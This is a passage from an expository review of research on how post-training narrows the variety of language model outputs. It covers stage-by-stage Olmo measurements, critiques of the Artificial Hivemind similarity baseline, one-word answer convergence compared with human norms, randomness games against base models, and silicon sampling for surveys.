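Both full pipelines removed about two thirds of the base model's variety in meaning. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16 to about 1.8. Nearly all of the Think pipeline's loss came at SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct pipeline kept some variety after SFT, and DPO removed much of it.

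Instruct's figure of −38 includes diversity lost in Think's SFT, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from Think's already collapsed SFT model instead of the base model. Training on the broader data raised diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks, and on the median task it recovered 40% of what Think's SFT had removed. SFT can therefore add variety to a model that has too little. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, likewise found that fine-tuning on machine-written text from diverse sources can lessen the collapse.

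The number of sources could plausibly explain the difference between Think and Instruct, but the Olmo comparison does not isolate it. Instruct's examples also lacked reasoning traces and included calls to software tools, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that collapse varies together with the data. They also note that both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader data affected when variety was lost more than how much remained. They advise developers who value variety to take SFT examples from more than one or two models.

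The averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base score, and RLVR then removed 37%. That drop fits Sinha and colleagues' prediction that common correct answers crowd out rare ones when training has no KL penalty. In the Think line, RLVR slightly increased diversity on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity had already reached its minimum, so it could only increase.

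RL-Zero models are poor assistants, although the method appears to preserve variety. They answered between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On everyday instructions, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the answers of RL-Zero-General, the version with mixed rewards, to the base model's in 77% of comparisons, but that version kept less than half of the base model's diversity on the same task. A large loss of diversity did not always come with preferred answers, though. The version rewarded for following instructions lost almost as much diversity on this task and won only 33% of its comparisons.

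### Does the reasoning cause the sameness?

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may lead them to the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block, so the model went straight to its reply.

Suppressing the model's reasoning lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points on algebra problems and 32 on geometry. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, and it fell by about half on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers conclude that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity and that the loss of diversity is in the model's parameters.

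The paper's scores for summaries do not fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the final Think model's summaries were more diverse but much worse, as measured by their win rate against human-written references. On Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 and the win rate fell from 38% to 13%. On one set of news articles, diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22 and the win rate fell from 98% to 50%. On another, diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.17 and the win rate fell from 96% to 74%. Bad summaries can differ in many ways, so this may not be variety that anyone would want. The conclusion holds for mathematics and for questions about values, but in summarization the way the model produces its answer clearly matters.

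### Stories with varied words and similar content

Most readers would want variety in fiction, and fiction best shows how an assistant can seem varied while repeating itself. Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 500 story prompts. The last row shows how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred a model's story to the base model's.

| | Base | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording (distinct n-grams) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
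| Meaning (embedding-based diversity) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of different stories out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Entailment-based diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Preferred to the base model's story | – | 97% | 97% |

Post-training more than tripled the score for diversity of wording and cut the score for diversity of meaning by almost two thirds. A reader would find a richer vocabulary and fewer repeated phrases, but 16 responses to the same story request would describe much the same thing.

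Most of the narrowing and most of the improvement happened during SFT. After that stage alone, Think's stories scored 0.24 for meaning and won 97% of their comparisons, while Instruct's scored 0.28 and won 93%. Preference training then made the stories slightly narrower and slightly better. The RL-Zero models, which were trained without example stories, kept all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons.

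The rise in the wording score may be partly an artefact, because base models tend to repeat phrases in loops at low temperatures, which leaves few distinct n-grams in a story. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased its wording score from 0.23 to 0.36. That is still far below 0.80, so looping at the lower temperature explains at most part of the gap.

The fall in diversity of meaning also has more than one possible explanation. Entailment-based scores stayed above 1, so sentences in different stories still contradicted each other on balance. The heroine might live in one story and die in another, for example. Embedding similarity can rise because plots converge or because every story takes on the same polished tone. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports a narrower range of arcs and openings, which suggests that more than tone is involved. This narrowing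 persisted after diversity-preserving training, so developers do not yet have a proven way to restore that variety.

On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's embedding-based diversity, but its answers still contradicted one another on balance, with an entailment-based score of 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether that reflects several real points of view or incoherence. Instruct's score dropped to 0.95, which suggests its opinions converged along with its phrasing.

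### Losing mistakes and losing ideas

A base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong, and losing that kind of variety is not a problem. To separate it from variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues use tasks where a program can check the answer. They compute diversity once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls over all the answers but not among the correct ones, training has only removed mistakes. If it also falls among the correct ones, the model has lost some ways of answering correctly.

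| | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| MBPP (programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 |

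On HumanEval, the base model's working programs were only slightly more varied than Instruct's. Across all programs, the base model was four times as varied, but nearly all of that difference came from broken programs. IFEval prompts set checkable conditions, such as a word limit, and leave the content fairly open. Among the answers that met those conditions, diversity fell by more than half from the base model to Instruct. The drops on the other tasks were between these two.

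The table may understate the real narrowing, because the base model's correct answers come from a different mix of problems than Instruct's. A weak model gets mostly the easier problems right, and those tend to have one obvious solution.

Narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. A common technique is to collect several answers to a mathematics problem and take the most frequent one. On GSM8K this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. Think's single answers were still much more accurate than the base model's vote. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, voting made nearly every model less accurate. When a model repeats a misconception in most of its answers, the vote selects it.

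### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that a user cares about how many *good* and different answers a model gives, and that by this standard preference training helps. They built 108 programming tasks that specify an input and leave the program's purpose open. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests. Their *effective semantic diversity* is then

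$$\frac{\text{number of different behaviours among the valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 run, and each of the 4 behaves differently. It scores 4/32, or 0.125. A preference-trained model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 run, but those 24 show only 8 different behaviours. It scores 8/32, or 0.25, even though two thirds of its programs that run are duplicates.

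The real models, which came from the Llama and Tulu families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, followed this pattern. The researchers also tested 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity. The table shows the change from base models to preference-trained ones as an effect size (the difference divided by the standard deviation). By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

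| | Programs | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective diversity | +1.29 | +1.53 |
| Diversity of content, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Wording | −0.77 | +1.34 |

For stories, the second and third rows match the Olmo results: the content becomes more similar while the wording becomes more varied. Shypula and colleagues repeated the programming comparison with only valid programs and found that preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models, with an effect size of −1.31. The preference-trained models' gain in effective diversity therefore came from producing more valid programs, which outweighed the loss of variety among those programs.

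The story result needs more caution, because of how the score combines quality and difference. For two stories with quality scores $V$ and $V'$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$V \times V' \times (1-\text{similarity})$$

The score multiplies the difference between stories by their quality twice, so if training raises quality from 0.4 to 0.8 and halves the difference from 0.8 to 0.4, the score doubles from 0.128 to 0.256. A novelist who wants 20 usable premises might welcome that trade, but a magazine editor who receives stories from hundreds of people using the same model would notice the similarity far more than the quality. The score also depends on a single AI judge, which may favor conventional stories.

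The results of Shypula and colleagues and of Karouzos and colleagues are therefore compatible. If bad answers are discarded, a preference-trained model can give a larger number of distinct good answers than a model without preference training, from the same number of samples, even though its good answers are more likely to resemble each other.

### Too much variety

So far, the base model has served as the standard, as if its level of variety were the right one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), uses human answers as the standard instead. They measure how often two independent answers to the same question coincide. If answer $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$, the chance of a match is

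$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

and the *collision ratio* $R$ divides the model's chance by the human one. Suppose people split evenly between "yes" and "no", so that two of them agree half the time. A model that says "yes" with 90% probability agrees with itself 82% of the time, and $R$ is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. A little training could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but an early round of fine-tuning pushed its ratio on one survey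 to 2.22 before it recovered.

Programs almost never match exactly, so the comparison used the structure of the code. Two models' solutions were more uniform than people's accepted solutions and two models' were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches the human solutions. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

A short proof explains why this has to work eventually. Write $p$ for the human distribution of answers and $q$ for the model's. Then

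$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT on human answers reduces the KL divergence between the human and model distributions, so the gap in variety has to shrink. If the divergence is 0.01, the chance that two model answers match can differ from the chance that two human answers match by at most 0.1.

With little data, the error can go either way. Let $b$ be the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs. The expected gap is

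$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p) = \text{variance between runs} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b$$

The first two terms are never negative and make the model's output too uniform. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people favour, and if it is negative enough, the output is too varied. Both outcomes occurred among thousands of tiny models trained on artificial languages whose true probabilities were known.

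SFT is therefore not inherently biased towards sameness. However, ordinary helpfulness training teaches one good style of response rather than the range of answers a population would give. Developers would have to collect many human answers to each kind of request before this remedy could help an everyday assistant.

### The template as a trigger

Chat software wraps every request in the same chat template as the SFT examples. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template to test whether the template itself triggers the uniform behaviour.

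Removing the template increased diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, doing so doubled the embedding-based diversity score from 0.19 to 0.38. In one test, the researchers asked 1,024 times for a random news item. Nearly all the items were about science with the template, but without it they also covered sport, health, politics and other subjects.

The exact markers mattered little. Answers were still much less varied than with the bare instruction when the template used meaningless markers in the same layout, or the plain words "user" and "assistant". Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template raised the diversity of travel suggestions above the level of the bare instruction, barely changed that of stories, and cut that of book recommendations by more than half.

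Leaving the template out also made the answers worse. A reward model gave higher scores to the best templated answers, and a small Llama model fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of GSM8K problems when prompted with it and 24% without. Some of the extra diversity may come from text that does not answer the request, since a model without the template can revert to continuing a document.

Much of the loss in quality seems to come from the mismatch between training and use. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the small model on the same examples without a template. Used in the same bare format, it solved 44% of the GSM8K problems and wrote better general answers than the templated model. Its diversity score on one set of story prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the templated model. This result comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, but it suggests developers could keep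 some variety by changing the format of their training examples.

The template results also qualify the claim that the collapse is in the parameters. The comparison kept each of the five models' parameters fixed and changed only the prompt. As in Zhang and colleagues' test of verbalized sampling, some of the base model's variety had survived post-training, but the ordinary chat format kept it from appearing.

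### What helpfulness training adds

A base model should fail however often it tries if helpfulness training creates the abilities that make an assistant seem versatile, but it should eventually succeed if training only makes those abilities dependable. Karouzos and colleagues recorded how often a model's first answer was right and how often at least one of its 16 answers was right.

| | Base, first answer | Instruct, first answer | Base, any of 16 | Instruct, any of 16 |
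| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 56% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Algebra | 50% | 71% | 76% | 81% |
| Geometry | 21% | 43% | 50% | 63% |
| IFEval | 45% | 82% | 74% | 89% |
| HumanEval | 2% | 81% | 14% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 8% | 29% | 20% |

The base model could solve nearly all the word problems that Instruct could, but only about half the time, so post-training made it more reliable. The pattern was similar for algebra. On geometry and IFEval, the base model still trailed Instruct after 16 attempts, so training extended what users can get from the model in any reasonable number of tries.

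The base model probably knew enough Python for HumanEval but rarely wrote it in a form that passed the tests, which made the ability look as if training had created it from nothing. One RL-Zero model, which saw no example answers and learned only from rewards for code, got 67% of these programs right on the first try. On TruthfulQA, post-training improved neither the first answer nor the best of 16.

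The common belief about helpfulness training is therefore right about one kind of variety, the range of requests that a model can handle when simply asked. Post-training widens that range, and SFT in particular gives the model a richer and more polished vocabulary. But post-training reduces the variety of ideas a model offers in response to a single request. That variety comes mostly from the base model, as does the knowledge behind the answers. RLVR accounts for some of the gains in mathematics and code, so helpfulness training explains only part of the improvement in reliability.

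How far these results apply to current assistants is uncertain. The stage-by-stage evidence comes from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and the largest open models in these experiments have 70 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can sample the intermediate stages of GPT-6 or Claude. Nearly all the scores come from automatic measures and AI judges, which may miss what a human reader would notice first. The Olmo base model was about 14% more varied in meaning at its recommended sampling settings than at the settings used for the comparison, so the tables, if anything, slightly understate the loss of variety.

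## Samples from released models: how alike are the answers?

Anyone can send a released model the same request fifty times and compare the replies. This test needs no access to the training stages, so it works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as open models. It is difficult to decide how much similarity is too much, and critics of the best-known study of this kind think its threshold was wrong.

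### Fifty answers to one request

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to GPT-4 models. For the main tests, they sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 of these requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and looked at 25 in detail.

Each model's answers to the same request were usually very similar. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, and two returned the same answer character for character. For each request, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models.

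In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models to "write a metaphor involving time" and reported that nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

They also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers, and compared those ratings with the scores of reward models and AI judges. Agreement dropped when people rated the answers as similar in quality. This matters because preference training magnifies small reward gaps. Part of the drop is a statistical effect, though, because correlations usually fall when the items differ little, whoever rates them.

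### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too easy to exceed. It compares, for example, a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by comparison, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format.

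Their own baseline uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers of 43 models, provided by Jiang and colleagues, into ideas in two ways. Claude Fable 5 labeled the idea in each answer to 15 requests, and a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings of the answers to 50 requests.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
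| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, pairs as Jiang and colleagues reported them | – | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas already pass the 0.8 threshold. Much of the likeness in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question. An excess remains, since the original pairs pass the threshold two to three times as often. (The last row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, and the ordinary settings gave figures at least as high.)

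This excess is hard to interpret. The new baseline leaves out every pair that shares an idea, but some pairs in any group of people will share one, so human answers would also exceed it, by an unknown amount. But the baseline comes from model-written answers, so a common style may have raised it and hidden some of the real convergence. Similarity is also a weak guide to whether two answers share an idea. A random pair that shares an idea scores higher than a random pair that doesn't in only about 73% of comparisons.

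It is also unclear whether eight models is a lot. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model kept to its own kind of answer. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would be like a random draw and include about 22 models. Eight lies between the two, and there is no figure for 25 writers who really do differ to compare it with.

### One river and a long tail

A reader can classify the answers in the metaphor example without embeddings, by noting what each one compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 do this for two sets of answers. One came from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other came from the 43 open models. Columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors.

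| Time compared to | 15 newer models, all answers | 15 newer models, single metaphors only | 43 open models, all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

In both sets, the river is by far the most common comparison, followed by many rarer ones, such as a candle, a glacier or a calligrapher. The 43 open models in the recount are not the same group as the 25 behind the original example, so weavers may have been more common among those 25.

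The tail comes largely from five of the 15 newer models, which often replied with a list of metaphors to choose from. Of the 37 comparisons in that set, 26 appeared only in such lists. The critics emphasize the tail because it suggests that the models have other ideas available, but a user who gets a single metaphor gets the river about six times in seven. In this example, the reanalysis corrects the description of the answers but makes them look more alike.

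Metaphors about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about eleven other topics and had the AI labeler find the most common idea for each topic. That idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors for time and 72% for change, but only 24% for food and 23% for nature. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be faithfully copying a human habit.

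The critics describe a slightly different text from the current version of the original paper, dated 6 October 2026. They quote the original as finding that the answers "form just two primary clusters". The current version calls the weaver cluster "a secondary one", although its appendix still mentions a river/weaver "dichotomy". The critics also quote a sentence saying that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The current version plans future work on new training objectives and tests of different decoding strategies, and its authors write that they have not established what causes the sameness.

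### Asking for something less obvious

The claim about training rested on the min-p test, in which answers stayed very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule doesn't show whether other remedies would work, and that human ratings had never shown that min-p increases variety. They then tested a free remedy, rewording the request. They tried five new wordings on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers each time.

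All five prompts increased the spread of the embeddings. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings varies in. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all models combined. The poet answers were about a quarter shorter than the ordinary ones, so length does not explain the increase.

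It is less clear whether the answers contained more distinct ideas. Among answers that the AI labeler could sort, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labeler also couldn't match about 40% of the reworded answers to any common idea, compared with 20% before. Those answers may contain new ideas or may just be phrased oddly. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

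Models asked for something unusual can also converge on a new set of common answers. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, and they named four different fruits. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named twelve, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

### One-word answers, with people for comparison

In his main experiment, Parikh counted exact matches between answers, which avoids the dispute over embeddings. He sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, eight times each at a requested temperature of 1. The models range from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

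In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they answered "hammer" just as often. When asked for any word at all, they answered "serendipity" in 46% of replies. Word frequency alone doesn't explain these answers, since "serendipity" is rare in ordinary text. The top answer averaged 63% of replies, compared with the 12% expected if the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in writing.

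The one-word limit does not create the effect either. Without it, the models still named an oak first in 95% of their replies.

For 20 categories, psychologists had already recorded the first thing that people name.

| | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
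| "United States" for a country | 0.2% | 66% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Each model counts once in the last row, so the figure compares a group of models with a group of people. The people were American students who listed as many examples as they could in about 2004, and only their first answers are used here. A broader group would probably have varied more. The one large reversal, on countries, occurred because most of the students named their own.

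These figures address the objection about baselines for simple choices, but they don't cover stories or advice. The main evidence for longer answers is *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which found that 20 leading models gave much less varied answers than human writers. Its prompts range from rolling an imaginary 20-sided die to real requests from users. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the benchmark sorts a model's answers into groups that count as equivalent and scores the number of groups. The sorting uses a classifier trained on human-labeled pairs, so it is closer to a reader's judgment than a fixed similarity threshold. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

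### Are newer models more alike?

Parikh also scored how conventional each model is. For every answer $a$, the score uses the answer's share among the replies of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{times other models gave } a + 1}{\text{all their answers} + \text{number of different answers}}$$

A model's score is the average over all its answers. One extra bit means the other models are, on average, half as likely to give that model's answers. The terms added to the numerator and denominator keep the score finite for answers that no other model gave.

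Scores fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so these lines have become more conventional. Grok and Qwen moved the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of all 105 models, at 1.00. Some later Claude models scored higher, including Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, while others stayed low, including Opus 5.5 at 1.35. Once Parikh compared models of similar size, he found no clear trend across the industry.

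A model can score high by repeating the same unusual answer. Asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 gave "gouda" all eight times, while most other models gave "cheddar". DeepSeek v3.2, which scored 3.23, is unconventional because its answers vary. It gave eight identical answers in only 7 of the 96 categories, compared with 35 for an earlier DeepSeek model.

Some of the sameness depends on how companies run their models. Parikh found that switching off reasoning in 25 models that let users do so raised their average score from 1.54 to 2.10. Karouzos and colleagues had found that suppressing reasoning in Olmo 3 barely changed diversity on most tasks. The two studies measured different things, but Parikh's result suggests that a model that reasons before naming a tree is more likely to choose oak.

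### One mind or many?

When 150 people name the color that goes with a word, their answers can differ for two reasons. Each person may be unsure and answer differently from one moment to the next, or each may have a settled view that others don't share. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separate the two by asking everyone twice. For each word $w$, they compute

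$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the group of people, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)$ is the difference between person $s$'s two colors, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average difference between the colors of different people. If the score is near zero, people disagree with each other no more than they disagree with themselves, and the group might as well be one person asked many times. Real people scored 15.82 on average over 199 words.

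The researchers simulated groups with ten open models of 7 billion parameters. They raised the temperature, gave the model invented biographies, or put irrelevant or scrambled text before the question. No model came close to the human score. Irrelevant and scrambled text increased variety more than the biographies did, which is a problem for attempts to simulate a population by describing its members.

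The second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each thing. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below that, and they showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

In both tests, models trained on preferences generally gave less varied answers than the models they were paired with, though the Gemma pair was a partial exception. Most of the models they were paired with had been through SFT or similar fine-tuning, so the comparison concerns preference training and provides little evidence about how a base model would do. The one base model in the study, Llama 2, gave too many unusable answers to score.

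### When sameness loses the game

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it on tasks where predictable answers are bad. They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models strongly favored 7, and by a standard statistical measure, most were at least ten times further from an even spread than the base model.

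Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals much more even but did not make the process random. Random lists of ten usually contain about three repeats, and so did the base model's lists. The post-trained models mostly avoided repeats altogether, as people tend to do when they try to look random.

The models then played two games against a program that had access to the probability of each possible move and always picked the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

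| | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| After SFT (Tulu) | −21 | 6 |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu) | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's own assistant version | −50 | −38 |

The base model did not play ideally, but it was much harder to predict than the post-trained models. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and Meta's version sometimes put nearly all its probability on one move. It is unrealistic to assume that an opponent can read a model's probabilities, but a patient opponent could learn these patterns by watching the model play.

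Human judges in a small contest rated the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant. This trade-off fits the theory that raters reward familiar writing.

### Do people who write with AI become more alike?

The experiments that started this worry used models that companies have since replaced. Parikh summarizes two from 2024. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, writers with help from GPT-4 produced better stories that were also more alike. In the other, people who used a model to brainstorm did not notice that their ideas were converging. Padmakumar and He traced the narrowing to instruction-tuned models in particular. These results show that sameness can spread to human writing, but they do not measure how much it does today. Jiang and colleagues cite later work as well, including randomized experiments by Kumar and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that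 models are changing how people write and come up with ideas.

Human answers for comparison are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather some for three of the requests through a crowdsourcing site, but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### What the samples leave open

Samples from finished models can show how alike the answers are, but not which training step made them alike. Models from different companies may agree because they learned from similar web text, trained on one another's outputs, or were rewarded by their developers for similar answers. West and Potts's comparison keeps the base model fixed, but it is still partly ambiguous because the base model also produced 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin.

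To find the cause, researchers have to test models at intermediate training stages. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to two open model families after each stage, using the same sampling settings. The answers were already very similar after SFT. They think SFT mostly brings out tendencies the base model already had. In one test, they trained a base model to write metaphors using no examples about time, and it still most often compared time to a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not change this. However, the model did adopt an implausible metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it, so their conclusion that SFT cannot introduce a new favorite holds only for rare examples.

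Parikh found similar signs in the base models of three open families. Given about six of the most popular answers in a category, each base model ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This preference rarely showed in the models' output because they spread probability over so many other continuations. The favorites of today's assistants may therefore predate their helpfulness training, even if that training makes them so hard to avoid.

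## Survey simulations: can one model speak for many people?

Some researchers and market-research firms now put survey questions to a language model instead of to people. They ask the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who is coping on her income. They repeat this with hundreds of other descriptions and pool the answers, which should resemble the population's. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) credits the practice's name, *silicon sampling*, to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that GPT-3 could reproduce the spread of opinion in a large American election survey. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Lam, Voo and Ma counted 75 preprints that had used the practice by mid-2026.

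Silicon sampling needs role-playing and variety at once. If $Y$ is an answer on a numerical scale and $P$ is the persona, the spread of opinion in a population splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid P)\big]$$

The first term measures how far apart the average answers of different personas are, and the second measures how much people who fit the same persona disagree. Good role-playing can produce the differences between personas, but the disagreement within a persona has to come from sampling. If 60% of the people who fit a description favor a policy, the model should say yes in about 60% of calls.

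### Asking for a random draw

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee test whether models can sample at random. They first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, without giving it a persona. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 separate calls at temperature 1. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip an imaginary coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model avoided it but gave 37 in about half of the calls.

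They then told the model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction changed the answer but produced no variation.

A model can produce a 70/30 split across separate calls without seeing its other answers, if it gives the token "A" a probability of 0.7 and the decoder samples from that distribution. But when the model was asked for this split, the raw score of "A" exceeded that of "B" by 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Without the instruction about percentages, the gap was 6.5, or about 665 to one, so asking for a mixture made the answer more certain. By the softmax formula, a gap of 14.75 would need a temperature of about 17 to give a 70/30 split, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

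Jang and colleagues measure the error as *total variation distance* (TV). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, it is

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

For the model that always answered A, this is $\frac{1}{2}(|1-0.7|+|0-0.3|) = 0.3$, so 30% of its answers would have to change to match the target. The measure ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for distributions with no option in common. A model that always gives the majority answer scores well on lopsided questions. If 95% of people agree, its error is only 0.05.

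The same thing happened with real survey questions. The researchers asked five personas 20 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, repeating each question 50 times per persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona, the answer was the same every time. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the replies.

A real person asked the same question 50 times would also mostly repeat themselves. But each persona consisted of only six facts (race, sex, age, education, income and party), and many Americans who match on all six disagree with each other.

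### How the error grows in post-training

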